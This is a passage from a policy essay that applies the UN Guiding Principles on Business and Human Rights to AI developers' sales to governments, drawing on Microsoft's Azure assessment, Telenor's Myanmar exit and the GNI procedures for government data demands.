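The main product in the assessment was Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which provides storage, computing power and AI tools that customers use to build their own applications. Microsoft called the platform "inert" and compared it to materials that a city buys to build a bridge. Just as the city decides how to use the bridge, Microsoft argued, an agency controls its own applications and data, and it has a right to keep them confidential from its supplier. Microsoft added that even known or predictable abuse by some customers would not by itself make it responsible.

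Most of the civil society representatives replied with a "but for" argument, that without Microsoft's technology the agencies could not carry out some of these abuses as effectively. Many thought this established at least a direct link. Some said that Microsoft contributed to harm when it advised an agency on using Azure while knowing that the agency systematically violated people's rights. ICE was their main example.

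Smith and colleagues concluded that Microsoft was "at most" directly linked to harm when it only licensed standard Azure services, and they saw good arguments on both sides about whether even that link existed. They thought Azure resembled building materials, which a customer could turn into a warehouse or a detention camp, and they did not accept the "but for" argument for assigning responsibility. But they acknowledged that government agencies could not develop such sophisticated tools themselves, and that the tools made surveillance and privacy abuses easier. Although they decided that the Guiding Principles gave no clear answer, they advised Microsoft to mitigate the harm anyway.

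The Carnegie Endowment's *Restricting Exports of Cloud Services to Human Rights Violators* (2022) reports that there is generally no clear way to assess how cloud services are involved in customers' abuses.

The assessors were right that "but for" reasoning is too broad, since it would also implicate the electricity company. Their doubt about a direct link is less convincing. Principle 13 requires only that a business relationship connect the company's product to the harm. If ICE used an application running on Azure to choose whom to detain, its licence from Microsoft would seem to be such a relationship. Microsoft's view of predictable abuse also fits poorly with Ruggie's continuum, on which what a company should have known is one of the main factors. And Microsoft did not always treat Azure as inert. Its terms barred US police departments from using Azure's facial recognition and allowed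 it to suspend customers who broke the rule, a control that a cement supplier does not have over a bridge.

Some products fell between a standard platform and a custom system. At a Microsoft hackathon in 2018, staff of the San Diego County Sheriff's Department created Coptivity, a voice assistant that lets patrol officers look up a driver's criminal and mental health background. Microsoft promoted the app on its blog. The assessors saw no need to assign a formal level of responsibility for apps like this, though Microsoft had done more than supply materials.

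Microsoft was much more closely involved in New York's Domain Awareness System, which it developed with the city's police department and launched in 2012. The system combines camera feeds, licence plate readings, emergency calls, arrest records and gunshot sensors. Microsoft called it tailor-made and agreed to give the department 30 percent of the revenue from sales to other customers. This time the assessors found that Microsoft was directly linked to police abuses, to the extent that the system enabled them. They decided that Microsoft had not contributed to harm, but called the question "a close one".

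The assessors reached that decision by comparing the New York system with two examples from the UN's interpretive guide. In the first, a company contributes to harm by building and maintaining a detention camp where inmates are allegedly treated inhumanely. In the second, a lender is directly linked to harm because a business it lent to evicts communities in breach of agreed standards. The assessors thought the system was closer to the loan because it had a legitimate purpose.

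Ruggie asked whether a company had "enabled, encouraged, or motivated" harm. The assessors ruled out encouragement and motivation but accepted that such systems might enable abuse, and they did not explain why enabling it would not count as contribution. They also wrote that Microsoft knew that abuses in policing were systematic and severe. On those two factors, contribution looks at least as plausible as a direct link. In Microsoft's favour, the police department's rules for the system prohibit racial profiling, and the system does not use facial recognition. The assessors described the harms only in general terms, so readers cannot check how well those rules worked.

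Microsoft paid for the assessment, and Smith and colleagues opened their summary by praising the company as a human rights leader. But they also reported the critics' case at length and made recommendations that were awkward for Microsoft. They suggested that it consider helping to remedy harm where it had provided consulting services, even if its responsibility was unclear. They found no contract terms that mentioned the Guiding Principles, and wanted Microsoft to refer to its own human rights statement in agreements with government agencies. They also suggested a later review of its military business.

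### Does the comparison fit a frontier model?

The comparison with building materials applies only to the misuse of a product that works properly. A merchant who sells cement that crumbles is partly responsible for the collapse. In the health ministry sale, most of the harm comes from the model's own errors. A developer that could have measured those errors beforehand but didn't would find it hard to deny that it contributed to the harm, even though the ministry meant well.

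The comparison is stronger for the interior ministry, where the danger is misuse. How much stronger depends on what the developer does beyond supplying the model.

**Training the model's conduct.** A developer trains its model to help with some requests and refuse others. Unlike a cement supplier, it therefore influences what happens when an officer asks the model to rank callers by their hostility to the government. The developer's control is limited, however. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* warns that broad safeguards in a general-purpose model can block legitimate work, because content that is harmful in one setting may be acceptable in another. A request to list everyone a caller mentioned could help to find a kidnapper or to round up a protest movement. The developer is therefore more responsible for requests that are plainly abusive than for ambiguous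 ones. BSR's chatbot example, in which someone had to break through robust safeguards, does little to reduce the developer's responsibility if the model gives a ministry a list of dissidents on request.

When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer supplies a continuing service that it can withdraw, so its position is closer to that of a company operating a bridge. A 2018 human rights assessment of Microsoft's AI identified a continuing relationship as one source of leverage. Hosting may also let the developer see signs of abuse, unless the contract or secrecy rules prevent it from looking. BSR points out that a developer has much less knowledge and control after publishing its model for anyone to download. But it gave up that control voluntarily, so any judgement of its conduct should include how carefully it considered the likely uses before release.

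A developer that trains a version of the model on intercepted calls, so that it recognises activists' code words, is doing the kind of customisation the B-Tech project warned about. Other changes could reduce harm. Training the model on a regional dialect, for example, might prevent some of the errors that get innocent people detained, although it would also make speakers of that dialect easier to monitor. The developer has to ask what each change would enable the ministry to do, and to whom.

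A developer that sends engineers to set up the ministry's system is in roughly the same position as Microsoft was in New York. The engineers may see the officers' questions and the names on the watchlist, and after that the developer can hardly claim it didn't know. They are also the people most likely to notice abuse early, which Smith and colleagues considered a reason for Microsoft to continue consulting for police departments. This safeguard works only if the engineers can report what they notice to someone with the authority to act. Otherwise the developer repeats Yahoo's mistake in Beijing, where the staff who saw the request should not have been the ones to decide on it.

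Suppose a developer's usage policy prohibits tracking journalists, and a ministry asks for an exemption so that it can track them. If the developer agrees, it knowingly removes a safeguard, and all of Ruggie's factors point towards it having contributed to any resulting harm. Other exemptions would pose little risk to anyone's rights, such as letting an army's bomb disposal unit ask about explosives that the model normally refuses to discuss. Before lifting a limit, the developer should identify what the limit prevents and whether anything else will prevent it once the limit is gone.

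Developers can do several of these things for the same customer. If a health ministry uses the standard model with ordinary limits and after decent testing, the developer is only directly linked to most misuse. If the developer gives a hosted model, resident engineers and relaxed limits to an interior ministry with a record of jailing critics, it will find it very hard to deny contributing to misuse. Many sales will fall between these two cases, and the Guiding Principles do not give a precise boundary between direct linkage and contribution.

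### If one developer refuses, will another sell?

Companies often defend a questionable sale by saying that a competitor would make it anyway. Smith and colleagues took this argument seriously because they found nothing in their government interviews to suggest that agencies would buy only from Microsoft, and they feared that a replacement supplier might care less about human rights. They argued that Microsoft could promote better practice by continuing to supply the agencies. Microsoft held a similar view, at least for democracies with an effective rule of law.

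The argument that a rival would have sold the model anyway does not change how a company is involved in a harm. Ruggie's factors concern the company's own conduct and knowledge, not a rival's willingness to sell. Otherwise, three developers could each sell to the interior ministry because the other two would have, and none would accept responsibility. Under Principle 11, good works do not offset a failure to respect rights, so a developer cannot make up for the harm its own product does by keeping out a worse competitor. The likely replacement does matter when a company considers leaving, because Principle 19 directs it to consider what harm its departure might do.

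The argument also depends on whether a substitute would be worse, more expensive or slow to arrive, which companies seldom check. The interior ministry's officers now leave 450,000 intercepted calls a year unheard. If a rival needed eight months to deliver an equally good system, the developer's refusal would keep about 300,000 calls unheard. That is a large effect, though whether it is good depends on how many of the callers are kidnappers and how many are journalists. Refusal would achieve much less if the ministry could download an adequate transcription model the same day.

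The claim that a supplier is easy to replace is also in some tension with the claim that it should stay to exert influence. Microsoft's 2018 assessment listed substitutability among the factors that affect leverage, and a ministry with five other offers has little reason to accept conditions. The supplier may still do some good through the product itself, for example by building in access logs that the ministry doesn't mind having. A developer that relies on the substitution argument should be able to name safeguards it obtained that the rival would not have provided. If it can't, it has earned revenue without changing the system the ministry would have had anyway.

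## When should a developer refuse, suspend or end a state's use?

A developer that knows what a ministry is likely to do with its model, and how much of the responsibility it would share, still has to decide whether to supply the ministry. If the developer is contributing to harm, Principle 19 requires it to stop its own contribution, for instance by removing a custom feature or cancelling an exemption from its usage policy. It must also decide how to respond to harm that would continue after it stops contributing, and to harm to which it is only directly linked.

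### The questions in Principle 19

The unnumbered factors in the United Nations commentary to Principle 19 form a rough sequence. The developer should first ask whether it has leverage over the ministry and, if so, use it. If it has too little, it should look for more, perhaps by offering the ministry training or acting with other suppliers. If it still cannot change what the ministry does, it should consider ending the relationship, after a credible assessment of the harm that leaving would do.

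Government customers are hard to influence. BSR's *Business in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Contexts* notes that companies in such places typically have little leverage over government actors. A developer usually has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when the government still wants something from it. It may regain some if the government comes to depend on the model, but switching the model off would then do more damage.

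The more severe the abuse, the sooner the developer needs to see change. Ruggie made this point about relationships that are "crucial" to a company, which he accepted are harder to leave. He suggested that a relationship could be crucial if it provides an essential product or service for which the company has no reasonable alternative source. That describes a supplier, such as the only railway serving a mine, better than a customer. A ministry provides a developer with revenue, which it can also get from other customers. On this definition, few state customers would be crucial, however large the contract. An exception might be a government that also controls the developer's electricity or its permission to operate.

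A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show its efforts to reduce the harm. It should also be ready to accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

### No list of forbidden customers

The Guiding Principles do not list customers a company must refuse or set a number of detentions at which it must leave. Even at the end of Ruggie's sequence, the company should only "consider" ending the relationship. A list of forbidden customers would in practice have been a list of governments, and governments had to endorse the text.

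The Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* leaves members to decide whether to enter or leave a country, but requires a human rights impact assessment for either decision if the country restricts expression or privacy. GNI's assessors may review the decision afterwards. Members must consider whether their presence would endanger or empower users, in both the short and the long term. Some members have argued publicly that they can do more for human rights by staying.

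OHCHR's *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023) warns that leaving may improve the reputation of a company under public pressure without making anything better for the people who remain.

This flexibility makes decisions hard to predict. Neither a ministry nor the developer's own staff can tell in advance what would make the developer stop the service. Two developers could follow the Guiding Principles conscientiously and give the same ministry opposite answers. A developer that wants to keep the contract can always justify staying by arranging another meeting and describing it as leverage. The UN's Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights admitted that companies in conflict areas would find "no definitive answers", according to *UN Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights speaking at Responsible Business*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think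 tank. A developer can make its decisions somewhat more predictable by writing down its own thresholds before it signs the contract.

### When local law and human rights conflict

Under Principle 23, companies should obey all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. When the law conflicts with human rights, companies should look for ways to honour the principles of those rights, and the commentary adds "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances". They should also treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance.

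Ruggie did not tell companies to break local law, but refusing a sale on human rights grounds requires this less often than it seems. A country's law may allow the interior ministry to intercept calls without a warrant, but it seldom obliges a foreign developer to supply the software. Where it doesn't, the developer can legally decline, so it cannot blame local law for its decision to sell.

The advice on gross abuses is as close as the Guiding Principles come to a firm limit. Ruggie based it on the growing number of civil claims against companies in their home countries over harm done abroad. He also pointed to countries that have adopted the crimes in the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, and can prosecute companies for them. Directors and employees may also be personally liable. Treating the risk as a legal one changes who decides. Most large companies would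 not let a sales team argue that a bribe was worth paying because the contract was big, and the same should apply to a contract that might involve the company in torture.

### "Any lawful use"

Some governments want a contract clause that allows any lawful use of the model, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. The law is then the only limit on use, and in practice the customer interprets the law.

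There is a good democratic argument for accepting the government's judgment about its own use. IHRB's *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026) praises Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon, but agrees that strategic decisions about war are best left to legitimate governments and elected representatives. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, while the public has no comparable power over a developer's chief executive. A government agency may also know things it can't tell a supplier. And an army cannot rely on a tool whose maker might raise a legal objection halfway through an operation.

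The argument against the clause is that "lawful" means different things in different places. IHRB points out that each country decides what is lawful and can apply its rules differently in different circumstances, and that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do. Governments often interpret their own powers, sometimes in secret, and people who never learn they were watched cannot challenge it in court. The clause also gives the widest permission to the governments with the worst laws. Shi Tao's imprisonment, for example, was lawful under Chinese law as the authorities applied it.

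How far a developer should defer to a government's view depends on how well the courts and legislature check that view. Where judges regularly rule against the security services, a developer has little reason to think its own lawyers would decide most questions better than the courts do. The case for deference is weaker for secret programmes, even in a democracy, and there is none where the ministry writes the rules and nobody reviews them.

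Laws can also change after the developer has signed. The UN human rights office reports that Myanmar's army unilaterally amended the country's laws shortly after its coup in February 2021 to stifle expression and justify arbitrary detention. A clause allowing any lawful use, signed that January, would have permitted much more by the spring. A developer could limit this risk by tying the permission to the law as it stood at signing and requiring the ministry to report any changes.

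### Telenor in Myanmar

The coup also forced Telenor, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, to decide whether and how to leave Myanmar. Telenor began operating there in 2014 and had more than 18 million customers by 2021, according to the German broadcaster DW. The fullest public account of its exit is the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025). The contact point handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies but cannot order compensation. Telenor withheld some of its risk assessments from the contact point on security grounds.

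Before the coup, Telenor did much of what the Guiding Principles recommend. It commissioned several outside human rights assessments, published reports on government requests and lobbied for legal limits on interception. A consultancy warned it in January 2021 that the authorities' demands had become more severe over the previous year. But Telenor had not considered a return to full military rule, and it had no plan for leaving.

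The new junta wanted Telenor to hand over records of customers' past activity and to switch on equipment for intercepting communications as they happened. Under Telenor's internal manual, staff escalated risky requests for records as far as the chief executive. The company received 70 requests for records in 2019 and refused 14 percent of them. In 2021 it received 153, and it complied with every one that came after the coup. Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026), in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, reported for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the company handed over names, addresses, identity numbers, call logs and last known locations. Earlier NRK reports put the number of customers affected at about 1,300. Telenor did not dispute this with the contact point.

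One of them was Aung Thu, an activist whom the authorities were about to release from jail when the army asked for his data. SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* alleges that the local company escalated the request to Norway and then complied, although an internal assessment had found that doing so would infringe his rights. SOMO, a Dutch research group, supports the customers. If its account is right, the company escalated the request as it was supposed to, but this did not change the outcome.

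Telenor refused to activate live interception, citing the danger to users and European sanctions on the equipment, and decided that it could not stay in Myanmar on the junta's terms. It considered returning its licence, shutting down the network abruptly or selling the business, and chose to sell. A sale would keep phones working for its customers, including hospitals and banks, and preserve 734 jobs. In July 2021 it announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. It also argued that the sale would leave the country with one operator independent of the army.

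By November Telenor knew that the junta would probably insist on a local majority owner. M1 found a partner, Shwe Byain Phyu Group, that had publicly known ties to the army. This removed the argument about independence, but Telenor did not repeat its human rights assessment of the sale. It updated an assessment that month, but that one covered abandonment and insolvency, neither of which happened. Telenor's contract with M1 contained no specific human rights requirements.

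The sale closed on 25 March 2022, and the customer records went to the new owners. Telenor said that deleting them would have taken a long time, that the army would probably have noticed, and that staff at the data centre, which was under martial law, could have faced execution without trial. The new owners also got the interception equipment, which Telenor had already bought, installed and tested. A later study, which Telenor paid for, advised people to assume that interception was likely active on at least the four mobile networks by 2024.

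### What the complaint achieved

SOMO complained to the contact point in July 2021 on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar, eight months before the sale closed. Telenor asked to delay formal mediation for the safety of its staff, so the talks didn't begin until June 2022, when the new owners already had the data. The two sides agreed to commission the study and to explore a relief fund for people at risk from their digital records. SOMO's side proposed that Telenor pay $180 million, or $10 per former customer. Telenor wanted to limit the fund to teaching people about digital risks, and the mediation ended in 2024 without a full agreement.

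In December 2025 the Norwegian National Contact Point concluded that Telenor's due diligence had not matched the severity and likelihood of the harm. It mainly criticized the company for always putting its own employees first. It accepted that they were in real danger, but thought it unlikely that this danger outweighed the risk to customers in every case and at all times. It also found that Telenor should have reassessed the sale when the local partner appeared, should have put human rights requirements in the contract, and should now help with remedy. It did not decide exactly where Telenor stood on Ruggie's continuum between contribution and direct linkage. It thought Telenor's data could have been among the information the junta used to persecute individuals, though not necessarily a decisive part of it.

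Telenor (2025) replied that an employer cannot give instructions that put its employees' lives at direct risk. It also said that planning an exit before entering a country became a formal part of international standards only in 2022 or 2023.

Telenor's argument about its staff is strong for the months after the coup. The contact point did not identify any request that the company could safely have refused, and it had limited evidence for judging. The contact point's criticism of Telenor's conduct in the years before the coup is more convincing. Telenor could then have stored less data, warned customers about what it held and worked out how to protect local staff, without exposing anyone to the risk of execution. The army had never fully given up power, so its return was a foreseeable risk. Yahoo had made a similar mistake in China by deciding too late what data to keep in the country.

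The courts may go further than the contact point could. In April 2026, 1,253 former customers brought a class action seeking 100,000 kroner each. One of the lead claimants is the widow of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former member of parliament who was jailed a few weeks after Telenor handed over his data. The junta later hanged him. On 15 September, Norwegian police searched the company's headquarters. B.T.'s *Norsk politi sigter Telenor i sag om data til Myanmars militærstyre* (2026) reports that the national crime unit brought a preliminary charge of complicity in crimes against humanity, and that the security service brought another for breaching sanctions. Telenor said it had "no real choice", according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* reported that a court admitted the class action in the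 same week, and Telenor has appealed. No court has found the company liable, but Ruggie's advice to treat such risks as a legal matter now looks practical.

### Switching off a model

A developer that runs its model on its own servers abroad could leave much more easily than Telenor did. It could end the ministry's access within minutes, and no local employee would have to delete anything while soldiers guarded the building. The ministry would keep the summaries it already had. The developer might hold copies of the calls, so the contract should say when it will delete them. If the ministry required the servers to be inside the country, or the developer opened a local office, its position would be closer to Telenor's.

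Withdrawing the model would do different harm at each ministry. If the interior ministry lost the model, its officers would go back to listening to one call in ten. Some kidnapping investigations would suffer, but the police would still function. If the health ministry had dismissed its caseworkers and then lost the model overnight, 2 million claims could pile up. The developer should give the health ministry months of notice, or disable only the function that stops claims and keep the one that pays them running.

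Withdrawing has very little effect once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run it indefinitely. The developer can withhold updates and technical help and revoke the licence, but a ministry that jails journalists may ignore the revocation. Threatening to withdraw also gives the developer almost no leverage. It therefore has to make a single decision about all state users before release. Releasing the weights does benefit responsible users, since no company can cut off a hospital that depends on the model.

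A developer would find it hard to withdraw a model installed on a ministry's own machines. Telenor's interception equipment is the closest parallel. Telenor left it switched off, but this protected customers only until the equipment had a new owner. Similarly, if a developer delivered a model with voice recognition disabled, a later minister could order technicians to enable it.

### The interior ministry's request

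Suppose the developer in the invented example learns enough from its inquiries to answer the interior ministry. It finds that a court approved the surveillance of 3,800 of the 4,000 people, and that the court turned down 15 percent of the ministry's applications last year. The ministry watches the other 200, the journalists, lawyers and activists, under an emergency decree that requires no warrant. The units that investigate kidnapping and trafficking want the model most. A rival would need eight months to deliver something as good.

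The developer therefore has some leverage, which it should use before signing. It could offer a one-year contract under which the model runs on the developer's own servers abroad and processes only calls covered by a court warrant. The ministry would attach a warrant number to each call, and an independent auditor would check the numbers against the court's register. An officer would have to listen to the recording before detaining anyone. The contract would also let the developer suspend the service without paying a penalty.

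These terms would exclude the 200 critics as targets, so the model should no longer contribute to the 20 detentions a year that the reviewers had estimated. It could still summarise a critic's call to someone under a warrant. If the extra listening caught half of the remaining errors, wrongful detentions would fall from 10 a year to five. The contract would still not prevent most of the 60,000 callers from losing some privacy.

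On these facts, a conditional yes is defensible. Others could reasonably refuse, arguing that a ministry that already spies on its critics by decree is unlikely to respect a contract. The developer could answer that it can learn of a breach through the auditor and switch the model off. That answer might no longer work if the facts turned out to be different.

| What the developer learns | Decision | Reason |
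|---|---|---|
| The ministry insists on including the 200 people watched by decree. | Refuse | The developer would knowingly help to persecute them. |
| The court has approved every application for years. | Refuse | The warrant condition would protect nobody. |
| The ministry wants the model on its own machines. | Refuse | The developer could neither check the use nor end it. |
| The ministry has recently jailed critics on the basis of intercepted calls. | Refuse | The 10 percent estimate is too low and the ministry's promises are worth less. |
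| A rival can deliver the same system tomorrow. | Yes, if the ministry still accepts every condition | The developer has less leverage, but the safeguards would work as before. |
| The country is close to civil war along language lines. | Refuse for now | Even small errors could feed the violence. |

The last row reflects a 2020 report by the United Nations Working Group on Business and Human Rights. The report advises companies in conflict areas to study the causes of tension, the main actors and the company's effect on both. It also advises them to give more weight to harms that could drive the conflict, even if those harms would otherwise rank as less severe. For example, a two-day detention caused by a mistranslated call is a limited harm in a calm country, but in a tense one the same error could help start a riot if the model keeps mistranslating one minority's language.

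After signing a contract, a developer still has to decide whether to continue the service. Suppose that after five months a lawyers' association reports that police have arrested two journalists over calls the model summarised. Because the harm is severe, the developer should suspend the service while it investigates, and give the ministry days rather than months to respond. It could keep the kidnapping unit connected if it can separate that unit's use from the rest. Microsoft similarly cut off only part of its service when it disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. If the ministry admits the arrests and defends them, the developer should end the service, because it has learned that the ministry does not follow its conditions.

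### Case-by-case judgement or fixed prohibitions?

A developer could avoid much of this work by prohibiting certain uses for every customer. IHRB reports that OpenAI first accepted "all lawful use" in its agreement with the Pentagon, then revised the terms after a backlash to prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

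Fixed prohibitions are easier to predict, because a ministry can read them before it applies. An employee can cite them without proving that a particular minister is dangerous. They require less information, since a developer that never allows its model to compile lists of government critics does not need to estimate whether the chance of abuse is 10 percent or 40 percent. They are also harder to negotiate away one exception at a time.

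Telenor's record offers some support for fixed rules. It treated live interception as a "red line" and never crossed it. It judged requests for records individually, with escalation to senior managers, and approved them all after the coup. The company, the junta and the danger to staff were the same in both cases. The comparison is imperfect, because sanctions were also a reason for the red line, and Telenor said that it would probably have activated the equipment if its employees had been threatened. But it is harder for a manager to refuse armed officers when he must justify each refusal than when he has no authority to agree.

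Prohibitions work less well when their wording is unclear. A ban on mass surveillance, for example, may or may not cover surveillance of 3,800 people under individual warrants, which also exposes the calls of tens of thousands of others. One developer could allow it and another refuse, each claiming to apply the same ban. A ban broad enough to clearly cover this case might also stop police from searching a kidnapper's calls. IHRB notes some scepticism about whether such contract clauses would hold in practice.

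A list of prohibitions also misses uses the developer did not foresee. None of OpenAI's three prohibitions clearly covers a health ministry that passes migrants' addresses to the police. A reviewer working through Principles 17 to 19 would have a fair chance of noticing that problem. Case-by-case review also lets a developer treat a ministry in a country with working courts differently from one in a country without them, and change its decision if the courts stop working.

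A developer can use both methods. Prohibitions suit uses that no plausible new fact would make acceptable, such as finding peaceful critics to arrest. Most requests, including the interior ministry's, depend on facts that a list cannot include. The developer needs to review these against thresholds it wrote down before the customer asked for an exception.

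## How do technology companies handle government demands, and does the procedure fit AI?

Governments that aren't customers also make demands of AI developers. Police may want an ordinary user's conversations, and a minister may want a model to avoid a subject. Email, search and telephone companies have dealt with such demands for decades, and members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) have agreed on a procedure for answering them.

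### One demand, step by step

Suppose somebody breaks the windows of an education ministry during a teachers' strike. A police chief phones the local office of an email company and asks for the names and messages of all 1,900 people on the strikers' mailing list. The company's steps in this example come mostly from the Global Network Initiative's Implementation Guidelines.

The company first asks the chief to put the demand in writing. He should explain the legal basis, name the agency, and include an authorised official's name, title and signature. The company may accept a spoken demand in an emergency or where the law allows one, but it should then keep its own record. It also needs a policy for officials who won't put a demand in writing, and for those who send one through a third party to get around legal procedure.

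Next, the company decides whether the demand is justified. In its October 2025 policy brief on AI, the Global Network Initiative recommends a test of legality, legitimacy and necessity. The test comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of it. Governments should meet this test whenever they restrict free expression, and much the same test applies to privacy.

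Legality means that a public law authorises the measure and is precise enough for people to know what it covers. The chief's country requires a court order for private messages and he has none, so the demand fails this test. If he returns with an order, the demand must also meet the test of legitimacy, which means that its purpose must be to protect the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Investigating broken windows serves public order, so the demand passes. Necessity is harder to show, because the government has to establish a direct connection with a specific threat and choose the least intrusive measure that would work. The police are looking for perhaps four stone-throwers, and joining a mailing list has no direct connection with throwing stones.

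The company should therefore interpret the order narrowly. If it covers "records relating to the strike", the company could supply account details for the day of the damage rather than months of messages, and only for users inside the country. It can also ask the police to amend the order, for instance by naming suspects. If they refuse, it can seek help from other authorities or human rights bodies, or go to court. The GNI does not expect members to fight every demand, and they may choose cases by severity, cost, chance of success and whether the case is part of a larger trend. An attempt to identify 1,900 strikers would be a good case to fight.

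The company records the demand and its answer in enough detail for someone to review them later. It should then tell the users, but the Guidelines are surprisingly weak on this. When a company blocks content for a government, it should notify users, give the reason and name the authority responsible. When it hands over personal data, the Guidelines require it only to have explained its general policies. The Global Network Initiative's *Annex* to the 2025 brief goes further and recommends that, where the law allows, AI services notify each user whose information a government requests.

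These procedures depend on officials who will accept a question or a refusal. Telenor, a GNI member, escalated risky requests to its chief executive and still complied with every request for records after the coup in Myanmar. In such places, Guideline 3.4 may be more useful. It has members assess the risks of collecting and storing personal information in each country. An email company that deletes messages after 30 days, for example, has less to hand over to the police, whichever government is in power.

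### When a company needs an impact assessment

A single demand does not require a human rights impact assessment. Guideline 2.6 reserves these studies for larger decisions, once ordinary due diligence has shown that expression or privacy may be at stake. It lists six:

- reviewing and revising the procedures for government demands in an existing market
- entering a new market, particularly one that protects expression and privacy poorly
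- leaving such a market
- reviewing how potential partners, investments, suppliers and other related parties protect these rights
- designing and introducing new technologies, products and services, "and their use"
- acquiring a company or forming a joint venture

The list does not include sales to governments, so a developer would have to classify a sale under the use of a new product or the review of related parties. The Guidelines also require members to update an assessment when a product or a law changes materially.

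### What the GNI says about AI

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) regards AI as a set of software innovations that build on existing systems. Its policy page *Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies* argues that governing them does not require an entirely new way of thinking. The 2025 brief accordingly takes principles written for email and search and applies them to AI. The table gives an example of each of the brief's five types of government intervention.

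| Type | What it covers | An example from the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Hard governance | Binding laws, regulations and court orders | China requires training data to reflect "core socialist values". |
| Soft governance | Voluntary standards and guidelines | Singapore offers developers a free choice of testing tools called AI Verify. |
| Investment | Public money, subsidies and tax incentives | India pays for datasets in local languages. |
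| Procurement and usage | Conditions on what the state buys, and its own use of AI | A US order limits federal purchases to models free from "top-down ideological bias". |
| Informal influence | Diplomacy, pressure and threats without a legal order | Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias. |

Three of the examples concern what a model says about politics or values, but only China's is a legal command. The police chief's demand had an author, a legal basis and a court that might overturn it, and the email company could ask about each. A government can get the same change in a model without issuing an order, by threatening an investigation or offering a contract with a condition attached. The Global Network Initiative acknowledges that legality is often harder to establish for soft and informal measures.

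The annex goes through the GNI Principles one at a time. Every AI company, including suppliers of data and hardware, should have a policy for government interventions, document each intervention, interpret it narrowly and contest it if it is disproportionate. Boards should oversee the risks. Companies that deploy models should also tell users which laws affect the service and what data it keeps, and assess the risks of their training data.

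The brief discusses discrimination at length, but its annex keeps the GNI's formal scope to expression and privacy. A member that ignored wrongful detention or the right to life would not break any GNI commitment. However, the annex extends members' "best efforts" to end users "where relevant", which is the clearest basis in the GNI's rules for putting conditions on a state customer. It is an odd basis, because the developer would be encouraging an army to follow principles written for technology companies.

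### Handing over a user's conversations

The procedure applies almost unchanged when an order names one user. OpenAI's (2026) policy follows most of the steps the email company took. The request must name the official, identify the account, specify the records and state the period. In the United States, OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses what a user wrote. It notifies the user beforehand unless the law forbids it or circumstances are exceptional, and it can notify the user after a secrecy order expires. Anthropic also challenges or rejects requests that are too broad, and prefers agencies to ask a business customer directly for that customer's data.

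The first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data came to light in October 2025 and was fairly narrow. According to the technology site Gizmodo, citing Forbes, investigators of child sex crimes wanted to identify the suspected administrator of an abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. Government requests to OpenAI for content rose from 75 in the second half of 2025, according to the company's report for that period, to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

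The law on government demands for chatbot conversations is less settled than the law on email. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2026) argues that the US law on stored communications already requires a warrant for prompts and responses. The law firm Perkins Coie calls it an open question whether the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, covers conversations with a chatbot. People also confide in chatbots about their health, marriages and plans, so a chat history can reveal more than an email account. The rule on retention therefore matters more for an AI developer than it did for the email company.

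Orders that name no user are harder to handle. Stanford CIS (2025) raised the possibility of "reverse prompt warrants", which would require a company to find everyone who typed a particular thing. Suppose police investigating a poisoning ask for every user who mentioned the poison in the past month. The search might return 6,000 people, most of them students, crime novelists and worried parents. The request couldn't identify the accounts, as OpenAI's policy requires, but company policy doesn't override a court order, so the company would have to contest the order as overbroad. The digital rights group EFF wants chatbot makers to commit to contesting bulk orders, which it argues often fail the requirements for a valid warrant.

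Developers could make such orders harder to carry out by not building tools that search every conversation. But a developer may need similar tools to notice when somebody is planning an attack, so going without them could make attacks harder to prevent.

Developers sometimes start a disclosure themselves. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reports the arrest of a Florida woman over alleged threats against a sheriff's office. According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged the conversation, and human review and contact with law enforcement followed. Anthropic has not confirmed the case. Its policy lets it answer government requests without legal process in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm. When the company starts the process, it has no official to ask for a signature and no order to interpret narrowly. Developers need a separate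 rule for these cases that specifies how serious and immediate a threat must be and how much of the conversation to give the police.

### Keeping a model off a political subject

Suppose a communications ministry tells a developer that its model must not discuss last year's disputed election. The test of legality, legitimacy and necessity works well here, since the Human Rights Committee developed it to assess censorship. If the ministry relies on a law against "harming national unity", the law is probably too vague to meet the legality requirement. A ban on all discussion of the election would also fail the necessity requirement, whatever the ministry fears.

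The later steps are harder to apply to AI models for a technical reason. OpenAI requires governments that want content removed to identify it unambiguously. A government can identify a social media post by its web address, but a model's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks the question. A demand to restrict answers about "the election" could cover the vote count, the opposition's complaint, the protests afterwards or a school essay on electoral systems. To interpret the demand narrowly, the company must decide which of thousands of possible questions it covers, and no filter will separate them perfectly.

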